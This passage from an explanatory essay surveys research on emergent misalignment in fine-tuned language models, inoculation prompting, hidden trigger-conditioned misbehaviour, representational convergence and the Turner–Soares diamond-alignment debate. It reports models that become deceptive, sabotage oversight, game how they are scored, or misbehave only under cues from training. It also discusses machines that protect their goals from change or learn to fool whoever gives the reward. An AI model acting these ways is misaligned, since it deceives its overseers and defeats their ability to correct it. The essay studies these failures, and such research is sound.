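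Wang and colleagues also used reinforcement learning on a reasoning model, o3-mini, with a grader that rewarded bad answers. A numerical reward carries less information than a written answer about the kind of assistant being trained, but broad misalignment still appeared. Wang and colleagues took this as a sign that such misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it. More realistic training had a weaker effect. A model that learned to cheat on real coding tasks became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight, but not broadly misaligned.

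Wang and colleagues looked for that representation with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's activity down into many features. They examined the 1,000 features, out of 2.1 million, whose activity had risen most after fine-tuning, and kept the ten with the most control over misalignment. The strongest represented a "toxic persona". Adding it to the original GPT-4o caused misaligned answers, and subtracting it from misaligned models suppressed them.

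*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features* (Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues, 2026) traces similar features in four open models to their likely origins. Strengthening a single feature produced misalignment rates of up to 62%, and a search of a million web documents linked the features to stories about villains and domination. The network's broad category is therefore one that people also have, and the network probably got it from them. But a single feature doesn't account for the whole effect. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that other features become weaker during the same training, and that restoring some of them can realign the model.

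### Why the broad solution is easier to learn

In *Emergent misalignment is easy, narrow misalignment is hard*, Anna Soligo and colleagues (2026) found that a model could learn to give bad medical advice without becoming misaligned more broadly, but only when they added a penalty for changing its answers on other subjects. The narrow solution needed a larger parameter change than the broad one to fit the data equally well, and small random disturbances damaged it more. When they removed the penalty and kept training, the model drifted back towards broad misalignment. In these respects the broad solution resembles the flat basins favoured in singular learning theory, although the study did not test that theory.

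Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for a narrower solution by fine-tuning Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct on risky financial advice under five schedules that varied how fast it learned at each stage of training. No run behaved meaningfully better on other subjects while fitting the training data at least as well. The result covers one model and one dataset, but it suggests that designers won't get the narrow category just by adjusting the usual settings.

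They also built two datasets from a chemistry question-and-answer site, one from the most upvoted answers and one from the most downvoted. Both caused some broad misalignment, though the downvoted answers caused more. Since good chemistry answers aren't examples of malice, part of the effect may come from further training weakening earlier safety training. The correct answers in Wang and colleagues' experiments didn't cause broad misalignment, so the amount of weakening must depend on the data.

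In *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical*, Li, Dai and colleagues (2026) present the main challenge to the idea that the network has learned a general category of evil. They measured the distance between the original model's internal representation of each of 822 test prompts and its average representation of the training data. The nearer a prompt was, the more harmful the fine-tuned model's answer tended to be, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 over 12 combinations of model and dataset. Before fine-tuning, the correlation was −0.07.

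Li and colleagues rewrote the training data from advice into code, or from code into advice, without changing the content, which cut misalignment by 52.5% on average. They extracted a "misalignment direction" from each fine-tuned model, a pattern of activity that accompanies its harmful answers. In Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct, the directions for bad medical and bad financial advice were similar (an average cosine of 0.77, where 1 means identical), but those for bad medical advice and insecure code were unrelated (−0.04). Removing the medical model's own direction reduced its rate of misaligned answers from 4.5% to 1.3%, while removing the insecure-code model's direction from the medical model raised the rate to 15.3%.

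These correlations are probably higher than they would be for individual prompts, because Li and colleagues averaged the scores of up to 20 prompts at a time and reported the best-fitting layer of the network. The AI judge that scored the answers agreed only moderately with people. But the pattern held in all 12 combinations and across many layers. It doesn't rule out the persona features, which might respond more strongly to prompts that resemble the training data.

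Designers could measure this distance for a goal term before fine-tuning, which would be useful. It works like the inborn sense of similarity that Quine thought lets people learn from examples, except that the network's measure of similarity differs from ours. For example, a person sees the same bad advice in a chat and in a Python function as alike, but a network may not represent them that way.

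### Changing what the examples imply

If a model generalises from what its training data imply about the assistant, designers can try to change that implication without changing the answers. In *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) trained GPT-4.1 on maths problems with every answer in Spanish and in capital letters. Normally the model learned both habits. When they put the instruction "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example and left it out of the test, the model answered in English, often in capitals. When the instruction was about capitals instead, the model still answered in Spanish but didn't use capitals.

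The same method reduced emergent misalignment. When the training data included the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant", models still learned to write insecure code but rarely misbehaved elsewhere. The method also worked for a dataset of unpopular tastes, such as a liking for out-of-tune recorder solos. Training on that dataset had caused misalignment even though nothing in it was harmful. A similarly worded instruction that didn't mention the flaws in the code did not reduce misalignment.

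*Anatomy of Post-Training* (2026) describes the mechanism as explaining away. Let $\pi_0(y\mid x,C)$ be the probability that the original model gives answer $y$ to question $x$ in context $C$, and let $q(y\mid x)$ be the probability that training aims for. An instruction turns the neutral context $C_0$ into $C_s$ and makes the answer more likely by

$$A=\log\frac{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)}.$$

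The change that training still has to make is then

$$\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_s)}=\log\frac{q(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x,C_0)}-A.$$

Suppose the model would give a certain bad answer 0.1% of the time normally and 10% of the time with the instruction, and training aims for 50%. Training has to make the answer 500 times as likely without the instruction, but only 5 times as likely with it. The instruction therefore greatly reduces the pressure to change how the assistant behaves in general.

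This account predicts that the best instructions are those that already elicit the unwanted behaviour. Wichers, Ebtekar and colleagues (2025) tested this in a separate paper with the same main title, *Inoculation Prompting*, and found correlations of 0.57 to 0.90 in four of five cases. In the fifth, none of the instructions elicited the behaviour.

One of their experiments resembles the tank story. They trained Llama 3 8B to score restaurant reviews on data in which every review that mentioned ambience had a high score and every other review had a low one. The test data reversed this pattern. A training instruction to rate reviews higher if they mentioned ambience recovered most of the accuracy lost to the misleading pattern. Instructions about an irrelevant concept, such as shoe size, did much worse. The method can also be brittle. In an experiment on flattery, replacing "Behave as if the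 above solution is correct" with "Respond as if..." made the instruction far less effective.

Inoculation therefore lets designers steer a network away from a category without labelling any disputed cases. But they have to think of the unwanted category in advance, and the network must have learned what its name refers to. In one experiment, Tan and colleagues first taught a model that "Alice" writes in capitals and "Bob" writes in Spanish. "You are Bob" then worked well as an inoculation against Spanish, but "You are Alice" worked only weakly against capitals. Designers could try this method if they feared that a machine would learn the category "looks like a diamond on camera".

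### Good conduct with exceptions

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tried mixing harmful training examples with harmless ones, training on harmless examples afterwards, and giving the harmful examples an acceptable context. They found that models treated in these ways can pass the usual tests and still misbehave when a question resembles the training data. The table shows how often the models gave misaligned answers.

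| Training | Ordinary questions | Questions with a cue from training |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o on recipes, 20% of them for poisonous fish dishes | 0% | 8.7% when the user is bored on a fishing trip |
| GPT-4o on 20% insecure code and 80% harmless chat | below 0.4% | 22.3% when the answer must be a Python string |
| GPT-4o on insecure code, then 10,000 harmless chats | close to 0% | 0.41% when the answer must be a Python string |
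| GPT-4.1 on insecure code requested for teaching | close to 0% | 7.1% when the user mentions preparing a class |

Wang and colleagues found that 200 harmless examples were enough to suppress the misalignment caused by insecure code. The third row qualifies this more optimistic result, although the remaining 0.41% is small.

Inoculated models still showed the suppressed behaviour under some prompts. One dataset contained 90 harmless answers that matched facts about Adolf Hitler, such as his favourite composer, all in a distinctive format. After training on it, GPT-4.1 gave its name as Hitler in 31% of answers in that format. Inoculation, which here meant training with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character", reduced this to 1% or less in most runs when the instruction was then removed. When it was restored, the rate rose to nearly 100%. Some models also gave their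 name as Hitler when told never to adopt an unexpected character.

The opposite instruction can trigger the behaviour because the network's measure of similarity differs from ours. *Hidden-State Similarity Predicts Re-Elicitation After Inoculation Prompting* (2026) compared several ways of predicting which prompts would bring back an inoculated behaviour. Similarity between the model's internal states and those it had during training predicted this better than similarity of wording or meaning. The study covers two behaviours and two sizes of Qwen2.5, and its evidence is correlational.

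Networks have learned the category "harmless unless the answer must be a Python string" despite their simplicity bias, although it is as gerrymandered by human standards as "diamond until 2030, then zirconia". The training data contained both harmless and harmful behavior and an easy way to tell them apart, so a rule with an exception fit the data better than a rule for either behavior alone. A network's prior therefore gives little protection against an odd category if the network can easily detect the odd feature and using it improves the fit to the training data.

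### Categories in common

In *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as networks improve, even those trained on different kinds of data come to represent the world in the same way, because they all model the same reality. Such convergence would suggest that networks' preferences among categories are not mostly accidental, since accidental preferences would lead different networks to different categories.

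"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" mainly tested whether language models and vision models agree on which items are similar, using 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each item, it listed the ten most similar captions according to a language model and the ten most similar pictures according to a vision model, then measured the share of items that appeared on both lists. Better language models tended to agree more with vision models. The highest average score was about 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1, far above the 0.01 expected by chance, but most neighbours still differed.

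Rishi Jha and colleagues (2025) found stronger agreement between models of text. These models turn each passage into a list of numbers, and different models produce different lists for the same passage. Jha and colleagues trained a translator from one model's lists to another's without giving it both models' lists for any passage. Its translations had a cosine similarity of up to 0.92 with the correct lists. This is de Blanc's task on a larger scale, since the translator matched the two models by their structure alone. However, the models had learned from similar text, so their agreement doesn't show that very different minds would agree.

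Two papers from 2026 question how much the original test showed. Fabian Gröger, Shuo Wen and Maria Brbić pointed out that common measures of similarity rise with the size of the networks even without real agreement. After they corrected for this, most of the convergence in overall structure disappeared, but agreement about which items are neighbours remained. *Back into Plato's Cave* reports that even this agreement falls sharply when the comparison includes millions of items instead of about a thousand, and that the remaining agreement is mostly coarse. For example, a diamond's nearest neighbours among a thousand pictures may be other jewels, but millions of pictures will include zirconias, which a diamond maker needs to distinguish from diamonds.

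The evidence from small networks that researchers understand completely is also mixed. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues (2023) trained networks on simple algebraic operations and worked out how the networks computed the answers. Every network used solutions from the same mathematical family, but which ones it used was arbitrary. If larger networks are similar, designers could list the candidates for a category in advance but would have to inspect each network to find out which it had learned.

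Trained networks also agree only partly with people. Changde Du and colleagues (2025) collected 4.7 million judgements from AI models about which of three objects was the odd one out, covering 1,854 objects. The 66 dimensions that best explained these judgements were mostly easy to interpret and resembled those behind people's judgements. The same year, Florian Mahner and colleagues found that vision networks relied more on how things look, which can be the same for a plastic strawberry and a real one, while people relied more on what things are.

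### Concepts that people lack

Models trained on human text and photographs might share our categories only because they copied them. AlphaZero, a chess program from DeepMind, is a better test because it learned only by playing itself, without any human games. In 2022 Thomas McGrath and colleagues showed that many human chess concepts, such as king safety, could be read from its internal activity. The natural abstraction hypothesis predicts this kind of overlap.

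Lisa Schut and colleagues (2025) then looked for concepts that AlphaZero had learned but people had not. They searched its internal activity for patterns that distinguished its better lines of play from worse ones. They kept a pattern only if another copy of the program could learn it from examples and if it fitted AlphaZero's games better than those of human experts. Four grandmasters, all current or former world champions, tried puzzles based on these concepts and studied AlphaZero's solutions, and all four then did better on new puzzles.

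Four players is a small sample, but the result counts against the strong claim that people already use all the categories a capable machine would find natural. People could learn some of the concepts they lacked, which is encouraging, though it helped that the selection had removed any concept that was hard to teach even to another copy of AlphaZero. Chess also has fixed rules and a board that is represented in the same way for people and the machine, and a designer looking for "diamond" in a model of physics has neither advantage.

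### Could training produce a diamond goal?

In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem* (2022), Alex Turner described a scenario in which fairly simple training produces a machine that makes many diamonds. The machine would first learn about the world by predicting sense data and imitating people, and so acquire a concept of diamond much like ours. Trainers would then reward it for approaching and handling diamonds in many situations. Turner expected this to strengthen decisions based on the diamond concept, because that concept would be available early and would predict the reward well. Once the machine understood its own training, it would protect its goal of making diamonds from further change. The scenario doesn't require this to be the machine's only goal or the reward to be perfect.

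Nate Soares of MIRI replied the same month. He argued that training about diamonds alone would not produce a very intelligent machine, and that the tasks needed to make it intelligent would reward many other internal goals. Any diamond goal would be mixed with related goals, such as ones about glittering things, stones cut in a certain style, or being near diamonds. When the machine later reflected on its goals and resolved conflicts between them, the outcome would depend on details nobody had chosen. Soares compared this with people, many of whose values are active only in some situations. For example, someone who couldn't kill a stranger face to face might still drop a bomb.

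Emergent misalignment supports Turner's expectation that training will build on concepts a model already has. A few thousand examples, or a reward alone, were enough to engage an existing concept, but not the one a reader of the data would have named. GPT-4o surely had a concept of insecure code, as clear as any concept of diamond, yet training it on insecure code changed its behavior far outside coding. Rewards for handling diamonds might likewise strengthen "valuable things" or "whatever pleases the trainers" rather than "diamonds".

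The CoinRun agent learned to reach the end of the level instead of the coin, which parallels the related goals Soares described. Turner's plan includes varied situations as a remedy, because they would separate diamonds from the things that usually accompany them. A small amount of variety did help in CoinRun. Conditional misalignment looks much like the values Soares described, which are active in one setting and absent in another. In August 2026 METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reported that OpenAI agents in a test seemed mainly focused on how they were scored. This is closer to what Soares expected than to a goal about the task itself.

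Present evidence supports Turner's claim that training can attach to concepts a network already has, but also Soares's doubt that trainers can count on it attaching to the intended one. No experiment has yet tested their disagreement about reflection, because none of these models examined and revised its own goals.

Turner's story also depends on when the goal stops changing. *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* groups it with other plans in which a machine prevents further changes to what it wants. If training continues too long, the machine's goals come to fit the reward, including its errors, and the machine learns to exploit those errors. If training stops early, the goals depend on the order in which the machine happened to learn things, and it must extend them to new situations without further correction. A diamond maker's goal would have to stop changing after training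 had made it distinguish diamonds from glitter, but before the machine learned to fool whoever gives the reward.
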